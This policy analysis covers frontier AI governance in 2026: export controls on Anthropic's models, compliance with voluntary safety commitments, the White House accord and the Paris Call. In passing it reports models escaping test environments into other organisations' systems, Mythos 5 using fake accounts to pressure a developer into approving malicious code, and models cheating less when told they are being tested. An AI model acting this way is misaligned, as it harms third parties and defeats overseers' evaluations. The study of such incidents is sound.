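The strongest pressure on American frontier developers in 2026 came from a nominally voluntary scheme. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order telling agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

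The order states that nothing in that part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's aim as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing formal licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before the company could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could access their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American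 ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said it had done so at the government's request. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. It also promised to let federal authorities review its frontier models and test them for weaknesses before release.

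Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events turned a voluntary scheme into licensing in practice. No single step did so, in his view, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. He cites a July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Conner's think tank is a critic of the administration, but he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the secrecy and the president's sole control over the process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

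Just Security disputes this reading, arguing that the order created no licensing system and that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new law. It adds that courts would quickly stop any attempt. This is a fair account of the order, but the Commerce Department relied on export law instead, and its letter took effect at once.

The department's legal position may still be weak. Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls the action unprecedented and identifies two novel claims in it:

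- **The model is a controlled item.** Earlier rules covered a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its source code, but not the model itself.
- **Remote access is an export.** The department's own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of cloud software. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think it lacks that power now.

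An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the department lifted the controls after 18 days, and few lawsuits are decided that quickly. The department also faced little internal delay. Its export-control chief told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to, S&P Global reports. A developer can therefore suffer most of the damage before a judge decides whether the government had the authority to act.

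That damage could be far larger than the penalties in most security schemes. If the suspended models had earned a tenth of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic reported in February, losing them for 18 days would have cost about $69 million, more than 50 times the highest reported PCI DSS fine for a whole year. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's models at will.

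"Licensing in practice" reasonably describes how the government treated these two companies, though OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step and may have had its own reasons to cooperate. It is less clear whether it describes the whole industry. Under an ordinary licensing system, developers would also know what they had to do to qualify. The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration later declined to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according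 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some of this secrecy is defensible, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. But the government could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for refusal without revealing the tests. Conner also wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model.

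The threat of losing a model's sales gives developers a strong reason to grant early access, but much less guidance about which safeguards to build, because they can't see the standard they have to meet. They may spend more effort on staying in favour with officials than on safety. As a partial remedy, Anthropic says it will work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and a shared plan for responding to them. It hopes this work will become the basis for industry-wide rules. NERC's standards became law in much the same way, but they were public before Congress gave NERC the power to enforce them.

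## How well have AI companies adopted and kept voluntary standards so far?

AI companies have readily signed voluntary commitments but kept them unevenly. The largest developers have published more evidence of compliance than the smaller signers. Companies have done best on promises that cost little or help sell their products. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept a promise, because the wording is vague or the company controls the evidence. The White House accord of September 2026 now has deadlines but no stated penalty for missing them.

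### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues checked the earliest of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

- have staff and outsiders try to make the models misbehave (red-teaming)
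- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them
- publish what the models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
- research the risks AI poses to society
- use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer

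The researchers took 30 phrases from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. With 16 companies, that made 480 answers. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a point if it showed that the company had done what the phrase described. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

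The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

The average is slightly inflated because a company that made no audio or image models automatically got all four points for marking AI-generated content. Without those four indicators, the average falls to about 47%.

Companies did best where compliance was easy or useful to them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps market them, and every company except Apple listed inappropriate uses. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

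Protecting model weights had the lowest score, an average of 17%. This commitment had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points each, and only Anthropic said it had an insider-threat programme. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but the companies' individual scores work out at 17%.)

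### Why missing evidence doesn't prove a breach

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its weights well and say nothing, because a description of its defences could help a thief. It may also have given information to a government in confidence. Some signers largely do not develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

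The July 2023 commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signer's own best model at the time. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and the commitments may not have covered some of those models.

A missing document is stronger evidence of a broken promise when a company that kept the promise would probably have published it. Suppose half of companies keep a promise. If 95% of those publish evidence, a company with no public evidence has only about a 5% chance of having kept it. If just 30% publish, the chance is 41%. These numbers are invented, but rewards for reporting flaws are clearly closer to the first case, since a reward attracts nobody unless people know about it. Companies averaged only 34% on that commitment and eight scored zero,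 which is stronger evidence of a broken promise than the lower score on model weights.

A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that undermined it. The scores therefore measure claimed use and how well each company documents its work, not controls in place.

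The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company may have planned the same work before it signed. The White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers of future commitments report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months, and say what they changed as a result of signing.

In 2024 a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies showed progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and letting outsiders report flaws. These findings broadly agree with the scores, though the two aren't fully independent, since both rest on what the companies chose to disclose.

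### Who scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, scored highest. These companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

Early signers also scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. But this largely repeats the finding about forum members, because the July group consisted of the six forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average. It is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than whatever the forum members have in common.

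They may have scored higher because they are mostly large companies with staff to write safety documents, and because the commitments were designed with developers like them in mind. The forum has also published guidance partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments, which may have raised their scores. Membership itself could earn a point, since the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company took part in sharing information about risks. But one point is worth only about three percentage points, so it explains little of the 33-percentage-point gap.

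Large firms were also more likely than small ones to adopt Cyber Essentials. But an outside assessor reviews a firm's answers before it gets a Cyber Essentials certificate, whereas nobody outside the AI companies had checked most of the documents behind these scores.

### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments obtained more demanding promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would test its models for severe risks and what it would do about them.

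*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out the main promises. Signers agree to assess their models' risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If they can't keep a model below those thresholds, they promise not to develop or release it. This last promise is stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

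The companies had until the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signers without one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework limited to AI that runs on its devices. By December 2025 Nvidia had published a framework, but METR still listed the other six as having none.

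Twelve of the 20 signers (60%) had published a full framework about ten months after the deadline. None of the three Chinese signers (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu) had. Uptake among all developers of advanced models would be lower, because the 60% excludes developers that never signed.

The Seoul commitments don't account for all 12 frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, before the summit. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, and a deadline early that year probably prompted some of them. Companies may also have been preparing for regulation, since California's law and the EU's code of practice both deal with how developers manage severe risks.

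*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave the 12 frameworks low scores on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and for governing the whole process. The approach draws on industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power.

The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A more serious problem for monitoring is that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word. For example, a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can nearly always say that it provided them. Choi made much the same complaint about NIST's frameworks.

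Unlike the White House study, this one graded what the companies promised, so a high score would not show that a company had kept its promises. A company could also score badly and still be careful in practice. But if a promise is too vague to check, employees, customers and courts will struggle to hold the company to it.

### Companies that rewrite their own rules

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, assess their own compliance and can revise the text at any time, whereas a company that holds a security certificate has to meet a standard that someone else wrote and can change. If a developer finds a rule too expensive, it can weaken the rule instead of breaking it. In the model of the firm's decision, weakening the rule reduces the expected penalty, qP, because there is no breach to detect.

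Some evidence suggests that developers have used this freedom. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that an outside review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous blog post by a critic of the industry, describes a clause that lets a developer lower its safety standards if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

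The argument for such a clause is reasonable. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a developer that holds its own back loses sales and may protect nobody. But every developer can reason the same way, so the least careful one may set the standard for all of them. The clause also gives each company a reason to look for evidence that a competitor has already released a dangerous model.

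Anthropic has often revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, version 3.3 on 26 May and version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic says it has kept refining the policy because it thinks rules for such a fast-moving technology should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". It publishes each new version with a marked-up comparison to the last. It also has a policy for staff who want to report that the company isn't following its own rules.

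The number of revisions doesn't show whether the policy became stronger or weaker. Security standards change too, and would soon be useless if they didn't. A revision is more suspicious when it removes a specific duty shortly before the company would have had to perform it, and outsiders can check for this in the marked-up versions.

In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model had come close to the framework's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The timing could be a reason for concern, since a company whose model is about to cross a threshold has a motive to raise it. OpenAI could also have learned from the incident and been tightening its rules.

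OpenAI's spending is some evidence for the second explanation. According to Constantin, its new monitoring adds about 20% overhead to its computing. At that rate, monitoring $1 billion of computing would cost about $200 million. OpenAI would not have been fined for skipping the monitoring, so it probably expected further incidents to be expensive. In the model's terms, L had become large enough to justify a very large K.

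Developers have kept some demanding promises. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It aimed to do so by 1 January 2027 and said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This is more persuasive than a general statement about progress because the goal was specific, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

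OpenAI also stopped rolling out a new model in late September 2026 because of safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A developer that never intended to act on its safety rules would probably not accept such a delay.

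These examples can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because companies announce the goals they meet and outsiders may never hear about a test that staff skipped. To estimate the rate properly, someone would need to list every promise in a framework on a given date and check each one a year later, with access to internal records.

### The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7 code

Reliable figures are even scarcer for formal AI standards than for the companies' pledges. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no register of users, so any percentage would have to come from a survey. A software vendor's survey of its own customers would be a poor guide, because people who buy compliance software are more likely than others to use a framework. The word "use" is also ambiguous, as it was in surveys on NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework.

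Uptake of ISO/IEC 42001 should be easier to measure, since outside bodies issue certificates that can be counted. But calculating the rate of uptake also requires the number of eligible organisations. The standard is open to any organisation that develops or uses AI, which could soon include most large employers. A more useful figure would be the share of frontier developers, or of companies selling AI for sensitive uses, that hold a certificate covering their main products.

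The G7 countries' Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 commitments on matters such as risk management and technical standards. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have not signed it in the way they signed some national commitments. There is therefore no list of signers to compare with the number of reports that companies file under the process. The reports also come only from companies willing to describe their practices, and those practices are probably better than average.

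Without solid figures for these three schemes, the pledges are the better evidence of what AI companies do voluntarily. But they mostly concern the largest developers and provide little evidence about the many smaller firms that build products on those developers' models.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

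1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
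4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The clause about breaking into other systems was a response to real events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

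The companies had a large say in what they promised. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought of the accord and circulated the draft, according to news reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive helped gather support, and two sources said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had already promised them. The accord may therefore have changed company practice less than its four layers suggest.

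The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and scored higher on them than Nvidia, which signed the accord.

The original text had no timetable. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. They agreed to the following dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

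| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check that the company is complying |

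The last item is weaker than the others, since a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has arguably kept its word. The auditors also don't have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring one on 31 December and then wait a year for the first result.

Even so, these promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023. Wang and colleagues found it hard to judge whether a company was "advancing privacy", but whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day has a clear answer. Outsiders can check the roadmap most easily, because the companies have to announce it. For the other promises, they will depend on what the companies and the White House choose to disclose.

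Checking that a company has hired an auditor is also much easier than checking that the auditor is good. Since each company hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep its client happy, as do the laboratories that test card terminals. The auditor may also have little to measure at first, because the deadline for the auditor comes a month before the deadline for minimum standards. If each company writes those standards itself, the auditor could truthfully report that a company met weak standards. The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which could make the standards stricter over time.

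The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text says that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

A company that missed the deadlines would mainly risk embarrassment. If it falsely claimed to have met them, it might also break laws on misleading statements. The administration has shown it can do far more damage, as when it used export controls against Anthropic in June. But the threat of such action is a poor substitute for a known penalty, because officials might overlook a failure by a company they like and punish a smaller one by a company they don't.

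Visa also set deadlines for merchants to comply with PCI DSS, but it backed them with fines. The accord is more like CISA's Secure by Design pledge, which also called for progress but carried no penalty for failure.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on.

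### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after the accord, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Domyn, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. Four civil society groups added their support.

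Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list of signers but leaves out Sakana AI. According to the Canadian statement, the declaration remains open to new signers, which accounts for the three extra countries but not for the missing company.

The signers commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone commits to sharing warnings about serious incidents.

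In some ways this goes further than the accord. Results in a standard format would let outsiders compare different developers' models, which they can't easily do with the current safety frameworks. The shutdown promise covers models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

But the declaration sets no deadlines, and its wording on outside testing is weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a developer that already allows outsiders only brief access could continue to do so. The signers also commit to comply strictly with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised, so the commitment requires nothing where no such standards exist.

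*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

The table shows how some of the main developers have responded to the pledges described here. The scores are from Wang and colleagues. The second column covers full safety frameworks published by December 2025.

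| Company | Score on 2023 commitments | Published framework | 2026 accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | No | Signed |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Signed | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | Signed | No |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes | No | Signed |
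| xAI (SpaceX) | Did not sign | Yes | Signed | No |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No | No | Signed |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part in all four, and they scored highest on the 2023 commitments. Mistral signed the Paris Call although, by December 2025, it had not published the framework it promised under the Seoul commitments. Companies can sign whichever pledge suits them, much as firms can choose the easiest security certificate. No Chinese developer originally signed either 2026 pledge.

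## Where does the comparison between security and AI break down?

AI standards should reach a larger share of the companies that matter most than security frameworks did, because there are few frontier developers. But an AI certificate will probably be weaker evidence of safety than a security certificate is of security, because experts disagree about how to measure AI safety, models change faster than standards, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Aviation and nuclear power offer the best grounds for optimism, since voluntary schemes in those industries did well when a strong regulator backed them.

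### A handful of developers

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers more than a million organisations. When its regulator had 60 investigators, there was one for about every 17,000 organisations. A regulator with the same staff could assign three people to each of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Mitch and colleagues also expect the small number of developers to allow closer oversight. The chance of being caught, q in the model of the firm's decision, could therefore be much higher for AI developers than it usually is in security.

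Large firms in a concentrated industry may ask for binding rules. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*. In about 2018, telecoms companies told the government that it was "just asking us nicely to do expensive things". Their boards wanted to know whether they had to spend the money and whether competitors were spending it too, and with a law the companies could answer yes to both questions.

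With so few developers, a government that depends on one company's models may also hesitate to punish it. Researchers will struggle to measure whether a standard works, because a single accident among six companies could decide the result.

The advantage doesn't extend to the many firms that build products on frontier models. Martin says most developed economies still struggle with cybersecurity for small businesses, and AI standards will probably have the same difficulty.

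### Harm to people outside the company

Mitch and colleagues expect the public to bear most of the cost of a serious misuse or theft of an AI model. This weakens the developer's reason to prevent one. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an incident that does $50 billion of harm, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth $250 million a year to society. But if the developer could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt, the safeguard is worth at most $25 million a year to the developer. It would turn down a safeguard costing $100 million a year, even though society would gain from it.

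It is hard to hold companies responsible for the harm their weak security does to others, but the card networks partly solved this problem. They could often trace stolen cards to a shop and fine the shop's bank. Victims of an AI-assisted attack, by contrast, usually have no contract with the AI developer and may never learn which model the attacker used. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI companies also disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims or establish liability after an accident.

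We should therefore expect developers to underinvest most in safeguards against rare disasters. They have more reason to protect their models from theft, because the models are their own property, and to stop AI agents from damaging customers' files, because those customers can leave.

### No agreed list of basic measures

Martin says good evidence about what works is hard to find even in security. But experts agree on the basics. He says the main frameworks, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 27001, come down to five steps: work out what most needs protecting, guard the perimeter, detect breaches, limit the damage and recover. An assessor can also get a clear answer about some controls, such as whether a computer has the latest updates.

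AI safety has few checks like that. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, points out that developers often test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, rather than verifying that a model is safe or reliable. Even a perfect result on such a test is limited evidence of safety. If testers try 1,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million similar attempts would succeed. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers.

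Without an agreed list, developers choose from existing sources. Mitch and colleagues note that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mix of these, including NIST's catalogue of controls, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001.

Symbolic adoption is likely to be more common in AI safety than in security, since a company can satisfy a vague standard without doing much. Protecting models from theft is an exception because it relies largely on familiar security controls, such as strong logins and limits on staff access. An assessor could check a short list of these controls, much as assessors do for Cyber Essentials Plus.

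### Models that outpace the standards

Security standards already have trouble keeping up with technology. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found US officials had not updated their cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade. By then, some sites considered the standards irrelevant to them.

AI changes even faster. Anthropic's Fable model went from version 5 in June 2026 to version 5.2 in November, so a one-year certificate for the June model would have been two versions out of date within five months. The ITU says the process for creating formal AI standards needs to be much faster.

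A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem because it doesn't certify a particular model. The speed of AI development therefore favours this type of certificate, but buyers have the least reason to trust it because the evidence that it makes firms more secure is the weakest.

Martin is more hopeful about new technology. The internet's builders paid little attention to security, he says, but governments can set standards for applied AI from the beginning. Early standards seem most promising for basic design choices that outlast any one model, such as recording everything an AI agent does.

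### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave differently because it is being evaluated, whereas a firewall works the same way during an audit, even if the firm tidied up beforehand. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more aware of their situation than its other recent models.

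Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and some evidence suggests it can. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during its audits, it found that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the company barely estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

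A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. An auditor who saw only the second figure would underestimate the cheating almost fivefold. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and the model was told about the test instead of having to work it out.

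Even experts with access to the models can disagree about what good results mean. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. A customer who sees only a certificate cannot settle such a question.

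The earlier model of certification does not include this kind of failure, in which a certificate can be wrong even when the developer is honest and the auditor is careful. Larger penalties for false claims won't help if nobody has lied. Auditors could instead run each test with and without signs that it is a test, and compare the results with records of real use.

Continuous monitoring, a common remedy for audits that go out of date, may become less reliable too. To monitor an AI model, developers typically have another model review its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before release, reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

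### Cheaper paperwork and cheaper audits

AI can write a security policy or the minutes of a board meeting in seconds, whether or not the firm follows the policy or held the meeting. Let W be the cost of producing convincing false evidence, which the earlier model left out. Faking now beats honest adoption when:

K > L + qP + W

As AI pushes W towards zero, faking compliance becomes more attractive. The Delve allegations, if true, are an early example of how easily produced documents can make a certificate less trustworthy.

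AI can also raise q by making audits more thorough. Suppose 20 of a firm's 1,000 laptops lack a required control. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, but software that checks all 1,000 will find all 20. Microsoft has similarly put some of its testing team's methods for attacking AI systems into a tool that other companies can use.

Which effect is larger depends on what the auditor examines. If documents are easy to produce, the standards that suffer most will be those that auditors check mainly by reading what the client gives them. Easier testing will help most where auditors can access the systems themselves, as the frontier auditing proposal described earlier would allow.

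### What others have forecast

Mitch and colleagues made the most systematic forecast of how well AI companies would follow security rules. They compared US compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and card payments. They count seven regimes but list eight. They then designed three regimes for AI developers, plus a fourth option that relies on self-regulation.

| Approach | Likely compliance | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
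|---|---|---|---|
| Law covering all developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings reflect how strong each approach's incentives are. The first, a law, binds every high-risk developer. A company can avoid the second by giving up federal sales. Under the third, companies that join must follow the rules, but those that stay out risk only their reputation. The fourth depends on market forces.

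This reasoning fits the security record, but the ratings are less precise than they look. Compliance and security get the same rating in every row, although the hospital studies and the Equifax breach suggest that firms can comply without becoming secure. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to determine which existing regimes gave the best security, and they interviewed few current employees of AI companies. Their ratings concern protecting models from theft and tampering, and compliance with broader safety rules could well be lower because those rules are harder to check.

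The White House accord falls between the last two rows. Its signers have agreed to hire outside auditors, as they would under industry certification, but they do not yet have a common standard or a certificate that could be revoked.

Mitch and colleagues doubt that an industry body could enforce its rules without government powers, citing NERC and PCI DSS. NERC supports their point, but PCI DSS is a weaker example because card networks can impose fines through private contracts with banks. An industry body can enforce a standard if it controls something its members can't do without. In AI, the nearest equivalent might be access to advanced chips or cloud computing, but suppliers would have to turn away some of their best customers, and several suppliers develop frontier models themselves.

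Baker looks back to the 1960s, when several people began to use the same computer at once, and defence and intelligence agencies worried that ordinary users would see classified data. Many experts thought the answer was to set standards and test systems against them. Baker calls this approach "at best a partial success" but still considers it the closest thing to an answer. If the failures were partly political, as he suggests, better tests alone won't make AI standards succeed.

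*Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), published by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes three views among people who answered the agency's request for comments on AI accountability. Some thought security and privacy practices should not be a model for AI. Others thought existing practices were broad enough to cover AI already, partly because years of use had made them predictable. A third group wanted to adapt them, for example by paying outsiders who find flaws in AI systems.

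The differences described above favour the third group. Security practices can be adapted to protect models and report flaws, but they help much less in judging whether a model will behave well.

NTIA advised the government not to rely entirely on voluntary practices and to require some measures based on risk. It also noted that the Federal Trade Commission had brought dozens of data security and privacy cases in twenty years, some against companies that had broken public promises. An AI developer that publishes a false safety claim could face a similar case, so P is not zero even for a voluntary promise.

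Opinions on the 2026 accord are similarly divided. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) predicts that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work.

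### Aviation and nuclear power

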